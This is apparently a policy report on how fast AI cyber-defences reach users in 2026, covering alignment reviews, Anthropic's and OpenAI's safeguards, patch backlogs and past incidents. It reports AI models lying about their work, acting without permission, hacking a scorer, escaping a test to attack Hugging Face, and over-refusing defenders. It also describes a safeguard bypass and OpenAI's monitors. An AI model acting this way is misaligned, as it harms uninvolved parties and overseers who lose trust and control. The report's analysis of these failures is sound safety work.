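Alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend, can be quick. In February, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to a model, an early version of Mythos Preview, because it feared the model might damage its systems. The model passed, and staff started using it on 24 February. Anthropic writes that this use then revealed problems in its safety processes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI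 Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that Anthropic does not think reckless and deceptive behaviour has entirely disappeared from the final version.

A short review can catch a model that misbehaves often, but it will usually miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000. The chance that 1,000 independent tests all come out clean is

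(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

so the developer would probably see nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, it would need about 30,000 tests. A model that did 100,000 tasks a day for customers would meanwhile produce about ten such incidents every day. Chips do help here, because a developer can run many tests in parallel, but somebody still has to design realistic tasks and recognise the harm when it happens.

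OpenAI based one of its alignment tests on a real failure, the break-in at Hugging Face. It gave models very hard hacking exercises and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a big improvement on a behaviour OpenAI knew to look for, but it is weaker evidence about failures that have not happened yet.

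### Securing the weights and the training

The other stages protect nobody if a rogue system or criminal steals the weights. OpenAI responded to Astra's abilities by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting its saved copies and monitoring everything it does, including its written reasoning. Staff could not use a version until it had passed an alignment evaluation.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its machines. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs, meant for later versions of Astra, longer than that. It restarted a large frontier run on 28 August, but some smaller experiments were still on hold at the start of September.

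A pause in training, unlike a delay before release, postpones the date on which the developer has its next capability. If the rogue population's date stays the same, L shrinks by the length of the pause and D does not change. If open-weight developers learn partly by copying the leader, their date moves back too, and L shrinks by less. Either way, a two-week pause reduces the lead much less than a theft that would eliminate it at once.

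### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it, so a developer cannot simply remove a model's ability to attack and keep its ability to defend. In April, Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, by giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted its use to cyber security. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model of the same class. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had fewer.

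| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since wide internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Selected partners get Mythos Preview | 42 |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and partners get Mythos 5 | 105 |
| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to suspend both | 108 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | 122 |
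| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 127 |
| 1 September | Axios reports looser safeguards | 189 |

Anthropic may have needed some of the nine weeks between April and June to finish Fable 5, which was a newer model, so that time was not necessarily all delay. But safeguards were the stated condition for a general release, and Anthropic says it worked on them for months until they could reliably prevent misuse. In the last month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. That suggests skilled people were scarcer than chips, in which case the developer's advantage in hardware did little to speed up this stage.

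The main safeguard in Fable 5 is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a complete attack, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which is ordinary work for a defender. They also block a margin of requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin catches more attackers, including those who disguise their requests, but it also obstructs more honest users. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

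According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But that average covers all users, most of whom never ask about software flaws. A hospital's security team would have run into the block constantly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes this consequence in its headline.

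The June release is therefore a poor guide to when ordinary defenders got access to the model's hacking skill. Glasswing partners had it after 42 days, while a small company outside the programme still didn't have it after 105. Anthropic later relaxed the safeguards, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber security interruptions per session. Even then, a defender outside the programme had only part of what the partners had been using since April.

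OpenAI widened access to GPT-6 Astra much faster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that a limited set of organisations would get it first and paying customers "in the coming days". But OpenAI at first limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and warned that its safeguards would at times slow or stop legitimate defensive work. The safeguards seem stronger than before. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

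### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. It told reporters that the model ["didn't quite meet the bar"](Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

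Alignment tests revealed the problems, according to *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. The model was more inclined to deceive than its predecessor, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had and hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even where this was a security risk.

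Both faults would be serious in a defensive system. If a model reports that it has repaired 200 computers when it has repaired 150, the hospital that owns them will stop looking for the other 50. The alignment test therefore protected OpenAI's customers as well as its reputation, because an early release could have left those customers less safe than they believed.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. The cancellation therefore caused a delay of between two and six and a half weeks, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to launch. Defenders could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so they missed only the improvement.

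The case also shows how quickly a good test result can go out of date. On 1 September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "our most aligned model to date", and four weeks later it cancelled the next version for failing the same kind of test.

### How long outsiders get

Outside testers matter because developers have reasons to overlook faults in a model they want to sell. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that one such tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests. Most were by Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

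Testers have complained that they get too little time to assess new models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, instead of the months they once had. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release that same month, also said it had relatively little time.

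Testers will nearly always want longer, and they have a good argument, because more tests can reveal rarer behaviours. But detecting a behaviour that is half as common takes twice as many tests, so each further week finds less than the one before. Testers have a stronger case for the first few weeks, because an outside group has to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model before its results mean much. A deadline of a few days can end the work while the group is still learning.

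### Delays that the law imposes

Most of the delays so far were voluntary. Anthropic states that its scaling policy, which sets out its safety commitments, did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's own standards.

Three state laws regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and adds annual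 independent audits from 2028.

None of the three laws requires a developer to obtain a licence or wait a fixed number of days before a release. A company that has already tested its model can publish the report on launch day, and a yearly audit does not delay any particular release. SB 53 can still make a voluntary delay compulsory, because it requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the framework promises certain safeguards before a release, releasing without them could break the law.

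Federal policy also relies on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to share certain models with the government but, according to the law firm Pillsbury, expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the government would get access up to 30 days before other partners. Those partners include trusted defenders, so the full period could delay even them by a month unless it ran alongside the developer's own tests. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for this period in their release schedules.

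The only clear legal stoppage of 2026 came after a release. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The public was without Fable 5 for 19 days, or 15% of the 127 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and Fable 5's return.

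Anthropic says that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in the Amazon report. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the incident, but if it is right, the order withheld Mythos 5 from defenders while attackers could get the same result with other models. The fix, a new classifier, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming.

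The affair makes it harder to separate voluntary delay from legally required delay. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including earlier government access to its most capable models. A developer that has seen a competitor's product go offline overnight may treat the 30-day scheme as less optional than the order's wording suggests.

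Voluntary delay is also harder to keep up when competitors do not join in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI still went on to cancel a model, so competition has not ruled out such decisions, but it increases what a company stands to lose by making them.

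### When the system keeps learning

Continual learning makes test results go out of date, and this could happen quickly. OpenAI took 25 days to settle how dangerous GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability was. Cursor has updated its coding model as often as every five hours, and at that pace a model would go through 120 versions in 25 days. Even Anthropic's 24-hour review would cover only about one version in five. Developers can release a programming assistant without fully reviewing each version, but they probably can't do the same for a system with control over a hospital's network.

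Releasing only tested snapshots, as in the earlier example, would keep customers two to eight weeks behind the developer's internal version. If the developer instead lets customers' copies keep learning, the copies stay up to date, but just before each new set of test results they contain eight weeks of untested changes. Faster testing would reduce both the delay and the build-up of untested changes.

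Testing becomes a much larger job when copies of a system learn separately. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a system that learns from its own network. After a month there are 1,000 different systems, and a clean result for one is weak evidence about the others. A 24-hour review of each would take 1,000 days of testing per round. The developer could run the reviews in parallel, but its staff would still have to investigate the findings. Pooling the lessons into one shared model would reduce the number of reviews to one, but a harmful lesson from one hospital could then reach all the others.

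The developer can save time by testing only what has changed. OpenAI already re-runs the tricks that got past earlier safeguards to check that they no longer work. This catches old faults that return, but it is less useful for finding new ones, because a small change to a model's weights can alter its behaviour on seemingly unrelated tasks. Changes to notes are easier to check, since a reviewer can read whatever is new.

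The law is also unclear about when a system that learns a little every day needs a new report. SB 53 requires one when a developer substantially modifies a model, but each daily update may be too small to count as substantial.

Developers could also rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring during use. OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra that check its reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. Monitoring keeps working as a model changes, at least until the model learns to do harm in ways the classifiers don't recognise. OpenAI says monitoring cannot replace good alignment and will sometimes stop legitimate work, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and let it continue, but in a product that another company has built on OpenAI's models, the task stops. If that happens at night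 during a repair, the computer may stay unprotected until somebody comes to work.

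## Getting defences installed and working on other people's computers

Even after a defensive AI system passes all of its developer's tests, somebody has to change the software on the computers at risk before it can protect them. Those computers belong to other people, so the developer usually can't do this itself.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates and host a convincing fake of a bank's website. According to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programmers who maintain wolfSSL had fixed it by 22 May. But the fix protects only the devices that receive it. A router maker that uses wolfSSL has to add the new version to its own software, test the result and release it, and then the router's owner has to install the update.

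### From discovery to installation

The figures below for finding, confirming, reporting and fixing flaws cover open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. They come from the progress report and from a public dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) counts the flaws its models find. The installation time comes from a study by the credit-rating company Moody's, summarised in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

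| Stage | Time or backlog | Has AI shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 37,966 possible flaws in a year | Yes, greatly |
| Confirming it | 31,590 of those still without an outside review | A little |
| Telling the maintainer | 5,087 reported so far | No, people still limit the pace |
| Writing the fix | Two weeks on average for serious flaws fixed by May | Yes, when companies fix their own code |
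| Testing and releasing it | Up to five weeks for software with monthly updates | Little evidence |
| Installing it | Median of 87 days for flaws that attackers already exploit | No sign of it |

Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check the possible software flaws its models find. The firms reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed about 6,000 possible flaws in six months and that the company was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity". At that pace, the remaining 31,590 would take more than two and a half years to review, even if the models found nothing new.

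Confirmed flaws also have to wait to be reported. By 2 November the firms had judged 6,009 flaws to be real, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says it is also holding many real ones because it lacks the capacity to report them.

To get round this queue, Anthropic sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that does this automatically. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it for projects that already keep up with their serious, verified reports. Maintainers must then check the unreviewed reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that of the 34 Stenberg had assessed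 by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

The two-week average for writing a fix is too optimistic. By late May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and the average leaves out the other 455, including any that are slow to fix.

Companies fix flaws much faster in code they own than maintainers do in open-source code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's own software and suggests repairs, customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Between 22 May and 2 November, open-source maintainers fixed 532 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or about three a day, while receiving about 21 new reports a day.

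Many of these maintainers are unpaid, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. From 17 September to 6 October, the team that handles security reports for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped all work to give its volunteers a rest. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency came up and that the team will probably take another break around the end of the year. The curl project had already taken a break in the summer. A rogue population that found a serious flaw during such a break would have had a few extra weeks to use it.

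Once a fix is released, attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed, and AI makes this easier. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can now turn such public clues into working attacks, so keeping a flaw secret until everyone has a fix is less effective than it was. A rogue population could build such attacks with any model good enough to understand the fix, and use them against anyone who has not installed it.

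### How long installation takes

Companies are slow to install fixes even for flaws that criminals are already using. Moody's put the median time to fix at 87 days for these exploited flaws and 107 days for others. In Verizon's latest yearly study of data breaches, the median for exploited flaws was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Moody's appears to count from the day a flaw becomes public, while Verizon counts from the day an organisation detects it, which would explain part of the difference. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the exploited flaws, down from 38%, so the 43-day median probably leaves out many flaws that remain open.

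Verizon blames the number of flaws. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the total in its data, counting every occurrence of a flaw separately, rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year. Neither study covers the period since Glasswing started in April. The extra fixes that AI has produced may have slowed installation further, or may have pushed companies to automate it.

Many computers go unpatched for much longer than the medians. In any given month, close to 40% of the organisations in the Moody's study had an exploited flaw that had been open for more than 45 days, according to SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 86% to 97% of serious open flaws at 1,293 firms were at least 90 days old. This share overstates how slowly firms fix flaws, because flaws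 that are fixed promptly drop out of the count while neglected ones stay in it for years.

Past worms have done most of their damage on computers that hadn't installed an available fix. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited. The median time to patch an exploited flaw is now longer than that, at 87 days.

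### What Project Glasswing achieved

Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a frontier model before attackers have an equal one. It launched with 11 partners besides Anthropic. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among them, and says Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. About 50 partners had access by late May, and the programme later added around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

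In the first month or so, the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

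Maintainers were much slower to fix the flaws found in open-source software. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) recorded that they had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, by 22 May. By 2 November they had fixed 629 of 5,087, or 12%. After the first count, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

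The harshest criticism came from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, and just 15 new ones since September. Garrity took these numbers from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which lists fewer fixes than the dashboard's 629. Anthropic adds a flaw's details to the ledger only after a waiting period, which may explain much of the gap. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed about 200 flaws between early September and early November, which is still slow but far more than 15.

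His claim about quality is better supported. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Exaggerated ratings make it harder for tired volunteers to pick out the reports that matter.

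Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed findings are real, partly because the ledger contains more than 1,600 duplicates. He takes these as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. He did find 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. But *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings. The company sent many of these duplicates to maintainers before noticing the repetition. The 94.2% figure also includes real bugs that a maintainer may decline to fix because they pose no practical danger, so it is a poor measure of how many reports were worth reading.

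The public counts leave out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, because outsiders cannot see them (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). These repairs may be the most valuable part of the programme, since Microsoft's customers depend on them far more than on a fix to an obscure library. The evidence for them comes mostly from Anthropic and its partners, who have reasons to present the programme as a success.

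### Epoch AI's review

Some of these flaws might have been found without Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working attack that uses it. It combines about 15 benchmarks on exploits and puts the model around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

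The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also provided a lot of money for searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding one in a million lines of code. Mythos Preview at first found one minor flaw in curl, which several AI tools had already searched.

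Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage for defenders is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Its skill at building exploits helps because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. This saves time when confirming flaws, the stage where defenders are shortest of time. The same skill would save an attacker even more time, because an attacker with a working exploit is nearly finished, while a defender still has to get the fix written and installed.

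### The CrowdStrike outage

Defenders could install updates much faster if they skipped testing, but a faulty update can crash the computers it is meant to protect. This happened on 19 July 2024 with an update from the security company CrowdStrike, now a Glasswing partner. Its Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack and runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash brings down the whole machine. The update gave Falcon new rules for spotting attacks. The rules required 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one.

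CrowdStrike had a program that checked such updates, but a bug in it let this one through. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because none of them used the 21st input. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again every time they restarted, so someone had to repair them one by one. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

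Before the outage, CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the Falcon program, but it sent detection rules to everyone at once because they had to keep up with attackers. After the outage, it began releasing the rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines and checking for problems before each expansion. It also let customers choose when to receive them. In 2025 Microsoft began requiring security companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them.

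A staged release delays protection only slightly. Suppose a company updates 1% of 8.5 million machines on the first day, another 9% a day later and the remaining 90% a day after that. A fault as obvious as CrowdStrike's would crash 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Protection would arrive 1.89 days later on average.

Whether staging is worthwhile depends on how fast the attack spreads. If one update in 1,000 would crash every machine, and a crashed machine is as bad as a hacked one, staging avoids more harm than it causes as long as attackers take over fewer than about 0.05% of the waiting machines per day. Two days would be too long against a fast worm, but the company could shorten each wait to three hours, which is longer than CrowdStrike took to notice its fault. With three-hour waits, attackers would have to take over about 0.4% of the waiting machines per day before staging did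 more harm than good. Short waits don't help with faults that take weeks to appear, such as a tool that slowly corrupts backups.

### A worm that removed another worm

In August 2003 somebody tried to patch other people's computers without testing or permission. The Blaster worm was spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for a month earlier. About a week after Blaster appeared, a second worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix and restarted the machine. Its author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

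Welchia was apparently written to help, but it did a lot of damage. Each copy searched for other computers to clean, and the combined traffic overloaded whole networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. A single copy on a test network would have caused no trouble, so the author might have missed the problem without testing Welchia on many machines. A defensive AI that spread by itself could fail in the same way and would be hard for its makers to recall.

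Governments have since found a slower, legal way to clean up other people's machines. The US Justice Department announced in January 2024 that the FBI, with a court's permission, had removed malicious software from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers were using. Most were old models that their manufacturers no longer supported. The protection was temporary because restarting the router could undo it. Officials tested the procedure on the relevant types of router beforehand, but such testing would be much harder for an operation covering thousands of different devices.

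### When the defender's own tool is the way in

Whoever takes control of a defensive system gains all the access that its owner gave it. The larger its role in the defence, the more an attacker gains by targeting it first.

Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that every step except the hijacking could have happened without AI. He thinks the new element was that the victim had AI, "not that the attacker had AI".

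If Segal is right, companies that rush to install AI defences may be giving attackers a new way in. They can reduce the risk by limiting what each tool can do, recording its actions and requiring a person's approval for the most dangerous ones, but each measure takes time to set up. A tool that can only read a network is much safer than one that can also change it, but people then have to make the repairs.

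### Devices that nobody updates

Many cheap cameras, routers and television boxes never receive an update after they are sold, including the kind of household device on which small replicators might run. The manufacturer may have stopped supporting the model or gone out of business, and the owner often doesn't know anything is wrong. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide security updates for a product's expected life, normally at least five years. But its main rules apply only from December 2027 and will do little for the devices people already own.

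A hospital's scanner or infusion pump may run on Windows, but the hospital usually cannot install Microsoft's fix until the manufacturer has tested it, because a small change in timing could affect a dose or an image. US regulators generally don't require a new approval for a change that only improves security, so most of the wait comes from the manufacturer's tests and the hospital's need to find a time when patients can do without the machine. SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity* reports that healthcare, education and public finance often install fixes more slowly than technology and telecommunications companies, because they depend on complicated old systems.

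Factories and power stations may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install a fix. If a plant stops for maintenance once a year, a fix released on a random day waits six months on average. An AI system that wrote a perfect fix in a minute would barely shorten that wait. It could help more by testing the fix on a simulation of the plant, so that engineers felt able to install it at the next shutdown instead of the one after.

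Owners can protect some of these machines without changing them. They can disconnect a scanner from the internet, let it communicate only with the computers it needs, and watch for unusual traffic. In its May report, Anthropic recommends steps of this kind, such as safer default settings and thorough logs, because they don't depend on any one fix arriving in time. A hospital with enough staff can take these steps in days. They won't stop every attack, but they make flaws harder to exploit, including those nobody has discovered yet.

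### Do safeguards get in defenders' way?

AI models sometimes refuse defenders the help they need. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend networks against professional hackers. Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as requests that meant the same thing in neutral language. Refusals were most common for requests to make systems more secure (43.8%) and to analyse malicious software (34.3%). Telling a model that the user had permission made it refuse more often. The study predates Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the rates may have changed.

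Restricting a model to chosen defenders, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls "differential access", can help organisations that never get the model. A hospital that uses Windows benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows with Mythos Preview. It benefits much less if its weak point is a badly configured server or a program its own staff wrote, since none of the chosen defenders will look at either.

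Anthropic has tried two ways round this. Its Cyber Verification Program removes some safeguards for professionals who can show that their work is legitimate. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the second, a version of Claude Security in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't use Mythos 5 directly, and a person has to approve every fix. This version works well for a company looking for flaws in advance, but it is less useful to a security team in the middle of an attack, which may need to ask a model about an intruder's program at any hour.

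Wider access to better models would probably do little to speed up repairs to open-source software at the moment, because maintainers already have thousands of reports they haven't dealt with. Companies that own their code could benefit more. The customers who fixed 2,100 flaws in three weeks used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, and a stronger model might have found flaws it missed. Refusals and access limits are therefore likely to cause the longest delays at organisations with skilled staff and the authority to change their own systems.

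## How defenders fared when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest thing so far to a real test of these arguments. While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, hundreds of its agents, without being told to, left the test environment, worked together for several days and attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had far more computing power.

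OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest timeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the response from the victim's side. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed to leave out OpenAI's response, so nearly all the evidence about it comes from OpenAI. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of the records.

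### From the first message to the full report

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents first write a file to a shared OpenAI service without permission | – |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there for other agents | 22 |
| 26 May | Agents write to an outside site, Hugging Face, for the first time | 14 |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, but they let the test continue | 32 |
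| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents overload the service | 8 |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again, hours after OpenAI restarts its tests | 2.2 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face | 3.2 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to activity on its own network | 3 |
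| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests | 0.2 |
| 20 July | The two companies realise they are investigating the same attack | 1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 1 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model | 4 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 32 |

On 13 May, an agent searched Hugging Face's website with a user's exposed credentials. Agents first wrote to an outside site on 26 May, 45 days before the break-in. OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the break-in, so it was a missed warning but not necessarily the first stage of the attack. Counting only from 8 July, OpenAI had just over three days to notice that its agents had got out.

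### How 1,200 agents worked together

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198.

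About 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents shared discoveries much faster than OpenAI's staff did. At 04:38 on 11 July one agent got internal data out of Hugging Face, and by 05:04 the first stolen credentials were on the message board. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined the attack. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July, 40 days later, did not know about the board.

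METR thinks the agents did things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. Some specialised, and a few became coordinators. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. An agent that had nearly used up its computing budget gave its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. Others ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that the rest could learn how OpenAI scored the test. An agent acting alone would have had no reason to do this, because it would stop running before it could use the answer. Crawley and Tanaka's growth model, which the incident inspired, assumes that extra members help in similar ways.

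The agents wasted much of their effort, however. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. Most already had the right answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool that check. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

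The agents' methods also outlasted the agents that discovered them. When OpenAI rebuilt the overloaded service on 6 July, it erased the agents' messages. But the research model had been in training while an earlier message board existed, and its agents set up a new one within three days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Defenders who shut down a group of agents therefore also have to find its notes, and removing those notes doesn't remove habits the model learned in training.

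### Whose computing power?

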